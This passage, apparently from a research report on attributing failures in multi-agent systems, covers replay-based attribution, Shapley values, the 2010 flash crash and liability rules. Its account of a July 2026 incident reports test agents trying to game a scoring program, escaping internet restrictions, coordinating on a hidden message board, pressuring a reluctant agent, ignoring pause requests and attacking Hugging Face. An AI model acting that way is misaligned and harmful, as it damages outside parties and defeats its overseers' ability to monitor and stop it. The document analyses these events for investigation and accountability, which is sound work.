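Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because a run restarted at the lookup also has to make the decision again. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. Here that step is the decision to refund, after which the agent is committed to the refund. With 100 repeats, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from about 50% to 69%, so the effect is clear, but a drop from 100 to 98 would not be.

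Shah's rule and Zhang and colleagues' definition can select different steps. Suppose one agent copies the wrong account number at step 2, and at step 9 another agent skips a check it usually makes. Correcting either action would prevent the wrong payment. Zhang and colleagues would choose step 2, where the failure began, and Shah would choose step 9, the last chance to stop it. An investigator who wants to know where the harm came from needs the earlier step, while an operator who wants to prevent a repeat might start with the later one.

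Resampling also misses errors that an agent makes every time. If the agent always obeys hidden instructions, all 100 repeats end in a refund and no step appears to matter. The investigator then has to replace the action with a correct one instead of letting the agent choose again.

Shah's program can also change a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or switch to another model from a chosen step onwards. An investigator can change the tool's result or the conversation to test whether a link to another system contributed to the failure, and switch models to test whether the original model's own weakness did.

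Shah tested the program on two artificial cases with known causes, and it found the right steps in both. The tests used simulated tools because replaying a run with live tools could issue a real refund a hundred times.

### Checking that a replay is accurate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that replay should be the standard of evidence. They say anyone who blames an agent's failure on something earlier in the run should restore the run at that point, change only the suspected item and continue. They accept an estimate made without a replay only if researchers have checked the method against real replays.

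In ChainSWE, a test of software repair, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers first reset the code to a correct state, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier repairs. The inherited code caused the gap of about 22 percentage points. The other failures, about 41% of all attempts, happened even when the code started out correct. An investigator could not tell from the log of one failed repair whether the inherited code was the cause.

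A replay can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, restored each state five times and compared the copies with the original run. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

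The final result of the task was the same in every case, so anyone who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program instead of a language model, so it does not show how much such differences affect a model's behaviour. But it shows that an investigator should first replay the run unchanged and check that it matches the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier replay study of agents that reported such a measurement.

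### When two errors combine

The definition of a decisive error works poorly when harm has more than one cause. Suppose two payment agents, A and B, both approve a fraudulent payment of $100.

If the payment needs both approvals, correcting either agent's error prevents the loss, so both errors are decisive and choosing the earlier one is arbitrary. If one approval is enough, correcting either error doesn't prevent the loss, because the other approval still releases the money. Neither error is then decisive, even though each agent made a mistake that could have caused the whole loss alone.

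When no single correction prevents the failure, *DCFA* (2026) proposes choosing the one that reduces it most. That does not help here, because none of the corrections reduces the loss on its own.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of a group, offers another approach. The investigator starts with no errors, adds them one at a time and records how much each addition increases the harm. The result depends on the order, so the investigator does this for every possible order and takes the average. For two agents, with H as the harm that follows from a given set of errors, A's share is

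½ × [H(A only) − H(neither)] + ½ × [H(both) − H(B only)]

When the payment needs both approvals, the error added first adds nothing and the second causes the $100 loss. Each agent comes second in one of the two orders, so each agent's share of the loss is $50. When one approval is enough, the first error causes the loss and the second adds nothing, so each share is again $50. The shares always add up to the total harm, but they do not show how the errors combined.

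The interaction term does show this. It compares the harm from both errors with the sum of what each causes alone:

interaction = H(both) − H(A only) − H(B only) + H(neither)

The table adds a third case, in which A and B each approve a separate fraudulent payment of $50:

| | Both errors needed | Either error enough | Separate payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with neither error | $0 | $0 | $0 |
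| Harm with A's error only | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Harm with B's error only | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Harm with both errors | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Shapley values of A and B | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 |
| Interaction term | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |

A positive term means the errors together cause more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative term means their effects overlap. The same formula gives the 11 joint points in the investment firm's experiment with links and shared models.

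Neither measure explains why both agents made a mistake. They may have agreed to approve the payment, B may have copied A, or both may run on a model that misses this kind of fraud. The interaction term would be the same in each case. To find out whether B copied A, the investigator can hide A's approval and replay B's decision. If B still approves, an earlier agreement or a shared flaw is more likely, although B may have made the mistake independently.

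Joint causes may be common, but the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that most attribution methods still assume one cause and one effect. *AUDITA* (2026) planted faults in teams where some agents solved problems and another combined their answers, and it counted joint causes in 138 of 145 failures. This figure depends heavily on what counts as a cause. The combining agent could have prevented most of the failures by carrying out one of its duties, so its failure to stop an error counted as a cause alongside the error itself. An investigator who asks only which agent introduced the error would find far fewer joint causes.

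### Dividing blame among agents and times

Two errors give four combinations, but 20 give more than a million. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. They used three simulations run by language-model agents: an economy in which inflation became unstable, a financial market with sudden price swings, and a social network whose members' opinions drifted apart. In each, an extreme event occurred when a measure of risk crossed a threshold set by experts.

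Tang and colleagues treated every action by every agent as a possible cause. The market had 10 agents and ran for an average of about 27 steps, giving about 270 actions. To find an action's effect, they replaced it with a "safe" action that experts had chosen and recalculated the risk. Adding up an agent's scores gives that agent's contribution, and adding up the scores for one step shows when the risk arose.

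They ran each simulation with five language models. The table gives the lowest and highest average for any model:

| | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Share of the run left when most of the risk was in place | 46–79% | 3–22% | 0–2% |
| Concentration among agents (0 to 1) | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Agreement in direction (0 to 1) | 0.37–0.60 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.42–0.73 |

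The systems differed most in when risk built up. With GPT-4o mini, the economy had accumulated most of its risk by about step 10 of 34, long before the event, whereas in the social network the risk appeared almost immediately before it. An investigator who examined only the last few steps would therefore miss most of the causes in the economy.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small group of agents usually drives extreme events, but their concentration scores do not show this clearly. The market's scores are about 0.5, the score that would result if five of ten agents contributed equally and the others contributed nothing.

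They also conclude that agents tend to raise or lower the risk together. The agreement score is 1 when all contributions at a step point in the same direction and 0 when they cancel out. But ten equal contributions with random directions would score about 0.25 on average, so the market's scores are only slightly above chance. For 20 agents, the chance level is about 0.18, so the evidence from the social network is stronger. Even there, agents may move together because they coordinate, respond to one another or share a model.

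To check the scores, the researchers replaced the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones. In the market run by DeepSeek-V3.2, this cut the risk by 56%, compared with 8% for ten actions chosen at random. In the economy run by Qwen-Plus, it cut the risk by only 1%, and replacing only the top three actions increased it by 32%. The scores can therefore identify important actions, but replacing them does not always make the system safer.

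The method also has a weakness in interconnected systems. When Tang and colleagues replace one action, they leave the other recorded actions unchanged, even if an agent would have acted differently. Suppose one agent sells shares and nine others then sell because the price fell. If the investigator deletes only the first sale, most of the crash remains, so the nine followers get most of the blame. Shah's replay avoids this by letting later steps change, but each repeat then requires new decisions from the models.

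### What an investigator needs

All these methods need a log that records what each agent saw as well as what it did. Without the incoming messages, an investigator cannot tell whether an agent made a mistake or relied on someone else's. But even a complete log may not be enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the same record can support several causal explanations, and that blaming the last visible error confuses where someone detected a failure with what caused it.

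Replay also requires repeatable runs. Shah notes that a model on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The investigator then has to compare many runs instead of expecting an exact copy. If the provider has since replaced the model, the comparison may no longer apply to the model that failed.

Access to agents is harder to get when they belong to different firms. If a travel company's agent books the wrong room after negotiating with a hotel's agent, the company needs a working copy of the hotel's agent to replay the negotiation. Similarly, an investigator looking at two sellers' pricing programs has to run them together.

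*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the agent that caused a harm: the record is incomplete, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists because the harm emerged from many individually reasonable actions. Only the third suggests that the harm came from interconnection, and it is also consistent with a collective decision like the false accusation in the Panama Papers case.

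A failure with no decisive error may still come from two independent decisions. Suppose two agents at unconnected firms each publish the same confidential file. Correcting only one error would not keep the file secret, so neither is decisive. But the agents exchanged nothing and shared no faulty part. Each made a bad decision by itself, so these are two separate cases of autonomy risk.

Finding a decisive error does not rule out interconnection as a cause either. In the benchmarks, the answer is always an agent and a step, never a link or a shared component. Correcting the first agent's mistake in a cascade would usually prevent the harm, so that agent is the answer even if cutting one link would also have prevented it. To test for interconnection, an investigator has to replay the failure with changes to the links and shared components, as the investment firm did in its simulated market.

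## Two incidents examined: the 2010 flash crash and the July 2026 agent attack

The ideal way to investigate an incident is to replay it with one element removed, but nobody can rerun a day's trading on the US stock market, and OpenAI has locked away the model that led the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The evidence for both incidents therefore comes from records and from a few accidental experiments, such as a five-second pause in trading.

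### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading. It describes two collapses in quick succession, one in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and one in individual shares.

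Bad economic news from Europe had made prices unsteady all day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, according to passages that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted from the report. The Los Angeles Times (2010) identified the investor as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. The firm was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held against a fall in price. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

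FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's times for the worst minutes in the futures market, and CME Group, which runs that market, gives times for individual shares:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3%. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets buy the cheap futures and sell shares, so a large fund that tracks the index falls 3% too |
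| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price then starts to recover |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent while the E-Mini is rising |

The Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points within 15 minutes and ended the day 347 points down. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, according to passages of the report in TraderPlanet. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

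### The large sell order

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that regulators concluded the sell order triggered the crash. Without the order, prices would probably not have collapsed that afternoon. The collapse began within minutes of the order, which produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-Mini position since the start of the year.

However, the size of the order was not enough to cause a crash. The same firm had once taken about five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand, and no crash followed. Duffy (2010), the head of CME Group, testified to the US Senate that about 1.6 million E-Mini contracts changed hands between 2 and 3 p.m. on 6 May. The whole order was less than 5% of that. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, points to a footnote in the joint report showing that the program sold only 35,000 contracts while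 prices were falling and the other 40,000 as they recovered. For 17,000 of the first 35,000, it waited for buyers to accept its price.

The program's rule may have mattered more than the order's size. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes a loop in which the first sales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

Such a loop can run away if each contract the program sells causes it to sell more than one further contract. Suppose each contract it sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, because other traders pass it on among themselves. The program then sells another 0.09 × k contracts, and this number works like a branching ratio. If k is 5, the ratio is 0.45 and the effect dies out, but if k is above about 11 (1 ÷ 0.09), the ratio exceeds 1 and the selling can grow until the order runs out.

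In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept (27,000 ÷ 200), so k could well have exceeded 11. But these figures don't show how much of the trading came from the program's own sales.

Whether the crash would have happened without the order also depends on what replaces it. An investigator could suppose that the order was never placed, that it was spread over five hours, or that the program had a lowest acceptable price. The earlier sale is evidence that spreading the order out would have prevented the crash, although market conditions may have differed between the two days.

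### Navinder Sarao's false orders

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. The CFTC alleged that he kept nearly $200 million of E-Mini sell orders in the market for more than two hours immediately before the plunge. It alleged that he did not intend to carry them out, a practice known as spoofing. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

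At about $55,000 a contract, $200 million is roughly 3,700 contracts, while Waddell & Reed sold 75,000. The CFTC claimed only that Sarao contributed to an imbalance between sell and buy orders, which was one of the conditions for the crash. He used similar methods on many other days without a comparable crash.

His false orders were therefore not enough to cause a crash, but they may have been necessary for this one. They could have weakened the market by discouraging buyers before the large order arrived. The trading records cannot settle this, because they do not show how other traders' programs would have responded without the false orders. Beckers and Teubner claim that Sarao's fraud triggered the crash, but his guilty plea establishes only that he committed fraud.

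### Responses among fast traders

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines records of individual E-Mini trades. The 2014 revision concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. The version published in 2017 compares 6 May with the previous three days and reports that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

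This finding counts against Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture that systems respond more strongly under stress, at least for these traders. The traders' ordinary behaviour, harmless on most days, did harm when a very large seller arrived. High-frequency traders together held no more than about 3,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the 35,000 that the program sold on the way down. At first they bought from the program, but after several minutes they were competing with it to sell.

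Removing the fast traders altogether might not have helped, because the program would have lost its first buyers. If they had traded with the program but not with one another, volume would have been lower and the program would have sold more slowly. No record shows how prices would have moved in either case.

The pause at 2:45 is better evidence. E-Mini prices recovered afterward even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so interrupting trading was enough to end the fall. But the pause stopped all traders at once and gave buyers time to notice the low price, so it does not show that the fast traders alone had kept prices falling. The pause also did not stop the fall in individual shares, which by then had lost many of their usual buyers.

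Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit" for the crash. The evidence supports interconnection as the main source of risk. The fall in prices spread from futures to shares, and the programs sped it up by responding to one another. There is no sign that the traders coordinated. The large order was probably also necessary for the crash, but it was not an autonomy risk, because the program followed a fixed rule that people had chosen.

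It is less clear whether the programs' similar design contributed, as Beckers and Teubner believe. Kirilenko and colleagues classified traders by how they traded, not by their code. Programs with different designs may have behaved alike because they reacted to the same prices.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws, with many of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant them to work separately.

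*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

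The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out the expected answers by other means but reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. According to both accounts, the scoring program never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

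The independent investigation had limits that affect any classification of the attack. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack, and the investigators warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

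### Single decisions

Some agents broke their limits before they had any contact with other agents. On 8 May, four days before the first known message between agents, one agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task. According to OpenAI's technical report, it tried to get around its internet restrictions and failed. In July, agents with impossible tasks also usually started looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board.

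Impossible or very hard tasks seem to have encouraged this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Each agent also decided for itself whether to join the attack. Some recognised that it was outside their task and took part anyway, while others refused. One agent called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning before declining.

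Whether these decisions meet the definition of autonomy risk depends on what OpenAI foresaw. By July, some of its staff had already seen agents communicate and reach the internet without permission, so those acts were no longer unforeseen. But there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI expected the agents to attack another company.

### Coordination

The evidence for collective action, in which members adapt to one another and restore a joint outcome after a disturbance, is much stronger in the July 2026 attack than in any of the pricing experiments. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

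Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information that only others could use. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to do this. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that even a very long-lived agent would probably not have reached alone, although they did not test this.

The group could also recover from a disturbance. In one case, a file that a team was maintaining disappeared, and the agent responsible for it did not answer. Another member announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other agent and left the file alone.

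Agents also influenced one another's decisions. One agent had stopped because its task did not allow it to attack Hugging Face. It went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

The agents' coordination often failed. They ignored requests to pause and interfered with one another's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. But they were still coordinating, and they had rules for resolving such conflicts.

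### The unintended link

OpenAI had given the agents access to a shared internal service for installing software. The service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another and leave messages. They could not have formed a group without this connection or another like it.

OpenAI unintentionally cut the link once, in early July, when it rebuilt the service after heavy agent activity caused an outage. The rebuild erased an earlier message board, but agents had set up new ones by 8 July. The interruption is not a fair test of how isolated agents behave, because OpenAI had also paused many of its tests during those days.

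The link could pass on harm without coordination. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it against OpenAI's own systems. This episode was closer to a cascade because the later agents did not need to plan with the earlier ones.

### The shared model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of a shared flaw unless one knows how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. If 95% of all the agents OpenAI launched ran on the research model, one would expect the same share among the attackers even if both models behaved identically.

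Other evidence is more suggestive. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense to an outsider, perhaps because the sender and the reader were copies of the same model. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and it believes the behaviour came from training agents to work in groups.

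The agents also shared a test setup. In a test designed after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The agents' similar behaviour may therefore have come from the setup as much as from the model. The independent investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so a shared flaw is plausible but unproven.

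### Activity that OpenAI did not see

Much of the activity was hidden from OpenAI's leaders but not from all its staff. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found agents using a message board during a test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

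On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, OpenAI first received an alert that led it to the attack. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this result probably overstates what an earlier version would have caught.

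The result of the disclosure test is clearer. The staff who found the message board in June could have told OpenAI's leaders, who could have stopped the tests. Better communication within the company might therefore have prevented the attack.

### What a rerun with isolated agents would add

The evidence best supports classifying the attack as collective action that an unintended link made possible. It started when individual agents decided to cheat, and OpenAI's failure to notice let it continue. Under Beckers and Teubner's typology, both the attack and the flash crash would count as interconnectivity, even though the agents, unlike the trading programs, divided up tasks and voted on plans.

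No one yet knows whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face without one another. A rerun could test this by giving each agent its own copy of the software service and a simulated version of Hugging Face, while keeping the same tasks, instructions and time limits.

A fair comparison requires linked and isolated groups of equal size. Suppose a lone agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in. Among 700 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%. An investigator who tested only a few isolated agents would probably see no break-ins and attribute too much of the risk to the link. Even if none of ten isolated groups broke in, the true break-in rate for such groups could plausibly be as high as 26%.

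The rerun should count attempted attacks as well as successful ones. If isolated agents tried as often as linked ones but rarely succeeded, the intention would come from individual agents, and the group would mainly have made them more able to succeed. If isolated agents hardly ever tried, the group would have changed what its members were willing to do. Repeating both conditions with a mixture of models would test the role of the shared model, as in the investment firm's experiment.

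Nobody can run this test on the main model while it remains inaccessible. Rerunning it with GPT-5.6 Sol would test only the model behind about 5% of the attackers. Either model might also behave differently if it detected the simulation.

OpenAI may already have some of the answer in its records. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the message board, and the independent investigators analysed only those that did. Comparing the two groups on the same impossible tasks would show how often agents that never joined tried to attack outside systems. The comparison would be imperfect because the most persistent agents were the most likely to find the board.

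In the table, "shown" means the records establish a contribution to the harm, "plausible" means they fit a contribution but also fit another explanation, and "unsupported" means they give no good evidence of a contribution.

| Source | Flash crash | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Single system's decision | Unsupported: the sell program followed a fixed rule | Shown: agents began to cheat before they found one another |
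| Coordination | Unsupported: traders reacted to one another but maintained no joint outcome | Shown: agents divided tasks, took risks for the group and repaired its work |
| Link between systems | Shown: the fall passed from futures to shares | Shown: a shared service let agents communicate |
| Shared model or design | Plausible: programs behaved alike, perhaps only because they saw the same prices | Plausible: most attackers ran on one model, but they also shared a test setup |
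| Hidden activity | Plausible: false orders misled traders, but their effect on the crash is uncertain | Shown: OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board and did not stop the tests |

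## Liability rules that depend on the source of harm

The flash crash and the attack on Hugging Face each had several causes, but a court still has to decide who pays for such losses. Beckers and Teubner propose three rules that depend on the source of the harm and apply in a fixed order. The user of an agent pays for its wrongful decisions. If that rule does not apply, the members of a human-machine network pay for a decision they made together. If neither applies, an industry fund compensates the victim. Beckers and Teubner set out these proposals for new law most fully in their book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022).

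### The user's liability for an agent

Suppose a company stores vaccines for a hospital and lets an agent run its cold stores. The agent switches them off at night to save power, and the vaccines spoil. Beckers and Teubner hold that under current law nobody is liable if the people involved were careful. They would make the company pay as if an employee had switched off the cold stores. Their rule has five conditions:

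1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully, in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. Its action breaches a duty of care under a contract or under tort law, which covers harm between people who may have no contract.
5. The claimant can prove that the action caused the damage.

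Only the user is liable under this rule, because they chose to delegate the task. The manufacturer remains liable under product liability law for risks that come from building and programming the software.

The third condition could leave some victims without compensation. Suppose nobody could have predicted that the agent would switch off the cold stores, but its log lets engineers explain the decision afterwards. Read literally, the user's rule would no longer apply, because of that explanation. The network rule would not apply either, since the agent made the decision alone, and the fund covers only harm from several connected algorithms. The hospital would therefore lose its claim. Requiring only that the decision was unforeseeable would solve this problem.

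The fourth condition is hard to apply to K1, the trading program that lost Li's money. Beckers and Teubner call its stop-loss order unlawful but do not say which duty it breached. A human fund manager who makes a careful bet and loses does not have to repay the money, so a losing trade by K1 should not be enough to meet the condition. A court needs some standard of careful conduct for programs. Beckers and Teubner (2024) discuss this under the heading "reasonable algorithm" in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, the revised German edition of their book.

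The court could compare K1 with a careful human manager or with other trading programs. The second comparison is unreliable if most of those programs run on the same model. If nine in ten programs misread inflation figures in the same way, the mistake looks normal, and the comparison protects every firm that uses one of those programs.

### The network's liability for a joint decision

The network rule applies when people and machines work together so closely that nobody can attribute the unlawful decision to one of them or trace the damage to individual contributions, as with the false accusation in the fictitious Panama Papers case. The claimant must still prove that the collective decision caused the damage. The court then treats the decision as an act of the whole association and makes its members pay, including the producers, programmers and sellers of the software and the people who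 worked with it.

The members divide the cost by "network share", which depends on how much each benefits from the association and how much control each has. The idea comes partly from market-share liability. García-Micó, in a 2023 review of the book, traces that rule to US cases in the 1980s about diethylstilbestrol, a drug that harmed the children of women who took it during pregnancy. Many firms had sold it, and victims often could not prove whose pills their mothers had taken, so courts made manufacturers pay according to their share of the market.

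Network shares are harder to calculate, because control has no obvious unit, and Beckers and Teubner's article gives no formula for combining it with benefit. Suppose a court awards the accused firm $1 million and gives benefit and control equal weight:

| Member | Share of benefit | Share of control | Network share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 60% | 40% | 50% | $500,000 |
| Software producer | 30% | 50% | 40% | $400,000 |
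| Document host | 10% | 10% | 10% | $100,000 |

If the court considered only control, the producer would pay $500,000 and the publisher $400,000.

It also matters whom the victim can sue for the full amount. Under Beckers and Teubner's general rule, the producer is the main target and can recover the other members' shares afterwards. If the publisher in the example went bankrupt, the producer could recover only the host's $100,000 and would lose $900,000. But when they apply the rule to the newsroom, they say the victim could sue either the news organisation or the producer. Ochs (2025), a sociologist who reviewed the German edition, describes a "one-stop shop", in which the victim can claim from any member.

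The one-stop shop is the most convenient for the victim. Suing the producer first is harder to justify in the newsroom case, where the software worked as intended and the journalists chose what to publish. The best argument for doing so is that a producer with many customers can spread the cost of insurance among them.

The network rule also gives some users a reason to keep poor records. Suppose a complete log would show that the publisher's program alone made the mistake. The publisher, as the program's user, would owe the whole $1 million. If the log is missing and nobody can attribute the decision, the publisher owes only $500,000. A court could remove this advantage by assuming that the missing log would have shown the publisher's program to be at fault, unless the publisher proves otherwise.

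### The industry fund

The fund would pay for harm caused by interconnected algorithms when neither of the other rules applies. A public authority would run it and decide claims. Ochs explains that firms that help create the risk would have to join a "risk pool" and pay both before and after a disaster. Their regular contributions would depend on market share, while payments after a disaster would depend on what Beckers and Teubner call "problem-solving capacity", meaning a firm's ability to repair the damage or prevent more of it. Beckers and Teubner model the fund on the US Superfund, a programme for cleaning up polluted land.

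The fund needs both kinds of payment because crashes are rare and expensive. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a crash that leads to $5 billion in valid claims. The average cost is $50 million a year, so annual contributions of that amount would be enough in the long run. But if the crash comes at the end of the third year, the fund has only $150 million, or 3% of what it owes.

Market share is a poor measure of how much risk a firm creates. Two firms with equal shares pay the same regular contribution, even if one's program pauses when prices fall and the other's sells faster. A firm also pays nothing extra for using the same model as most of its competitors, although a shared model can greatly increase losses on the worst days. The authority could charge riskier firms more, but it would need evidence from experiments that vary the links and models.

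Connected systems often cross national borders. García-Micó reports that Beckers and Teubner would prefer a worldwide agreement but think the necessary cooperation is hard to achieve. They therefore propose a European fund and hope other countries will adopt its rules.

| Rule | When it applies | Who pays the victim | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's liability | One agent makes a wrongful decision | The user | The user |
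| Network liability | People and machines make a decision that nobody can attribute to one of them | Usually the producer | The members, by benefit and control |
| Industry fund | Connected algorithms cause harm together and neither other rule applies | The fund | The industry, by market share and later by ability to repair the damage |

### Whether the fund would pay for a flash crash

Beckers and Teubner propose the fund because programs that each act correctly can together cause great damage. The fund pays only if the interconnected algorithms have breached a legal duty, a condition meant to stop investors from claiming for ordinary price movements. But if every program follows every rule, it is unclear what the breach would be.

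One solution is to define a duty for the whole group. Suppose ten factories each stay within their own permits but together push a river's pollution above the legal limit. The breach of the river's limit shows that something has gone wrong. Beckers and Teubner's article takes a similar approach by attributing the wrongful act to the whole risk pool. A fund for trading losses would need a similar limit for the market, such as a maximum fall within five minutes when there is no major news.

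Without such a limit, the victims of the 2010 flash crash might receive nothing. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell, so it is hard to say which duty their programs breached. Navinder Sarao's false orders were illegal, but he was responsible for that breach, not the interconnected programs.

Beckers and Teubner say in a footnote that a case belongs under one of the first two rules if legal analysis identifies human involvement. Taken literally, this would leave almost nothing for the fund, because people design, start and profit from trading programs. They seem to mean involvement in the operations that directly caused the damage. They assign the flash crash to the fund because the programs traded too quickly for people to intervene, even though they believe a trader's fraud triggered it.

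This narrower reading is more sensible, but it does not clearly cover the flash crash. The large sell program had been running for about ten minutes before the worst of the fall, so somebody could have stopped it. Beckers and Teubner discuss the boundaries between their rules at greater length in the book.

The order of the rules could also discourage claims. An investor would first have to argue that one agent's decision caused the loss, then that nobody can tell whose decision it was, and finally that connected programs caused it together. A lawyer can make alternative arguments in one lawsuit, but the authority running the fund is not a court and might refuse to pay until a court had rejected the other claims. An investor who lost $20,000 would not spend $60,000 on a lawsuit to reach the fund. The fund could instead pay first and sue anyone liable under the other rules later, as insurers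 often do. It would need more money to start with, but the investor would not have to identify the source of the loss.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Experts may disagree about which rule applies, and the choice decides whether one company or a whole industry pays. Google's autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search, can connect a person's name with a false accusation. Beckers and Teubner's article mentions it as an example of a digital assistant, which belongs under the user's rule. García-Micó, who strongly supports their proposals, gives it as an example of interconnected algorithms, which belong under the fund.

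Classifying the source of harm matters less to a victim when one organisation runs all the systems than when they belong to different firms. If 700 employees broke into another company's computers as part of their work, the victim could sue their employer without identifying who did what. The same approach would make OpenAI liable for Hugging Face's losses, even if no single agent's action was enough to cause them. Beckers and Teubner's user rule refers to one agent and its action, so courts would have to extend it to groups of agents with the same operator.

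Other harms fit none of the rules. Suppose two sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high without communicating. No human-machine association has made a decision, and competition law in the EU and the United States generally does not forbid tacit collusion unless there is an agreement or other prohibited conduct. There is therefore probably no breach, and the customers could not claim from the fund.

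Failures caused by a shared component often do not need a fund. If a hundred banks use a model that misreads the same kind of invoice, each bank's customers can claim from their own bank under the user's rule, without having to prove that the other ninety-nine had the same problem. The shared problem would still matter to an insurer that covers many of the banks.

### Strict liability

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if nobody was at fault and nothing was defective. Many countries already apply it to the owners of cars and aircraft. Its main advantage is that the victim does not need to find the source of the harm.

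Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian. The robot may have made a bad decision, received a faulty map or reacted to a false warning from another robot. The pedestrian may never find out which of these happened, but can easily show which robot hit them. Under strict liability, the robot's operator pays the pedestrian and can then try to recover the money from the map supplier or the other robot's operator. These firms have the logs and technical knowledge that the pedestrian lacks.

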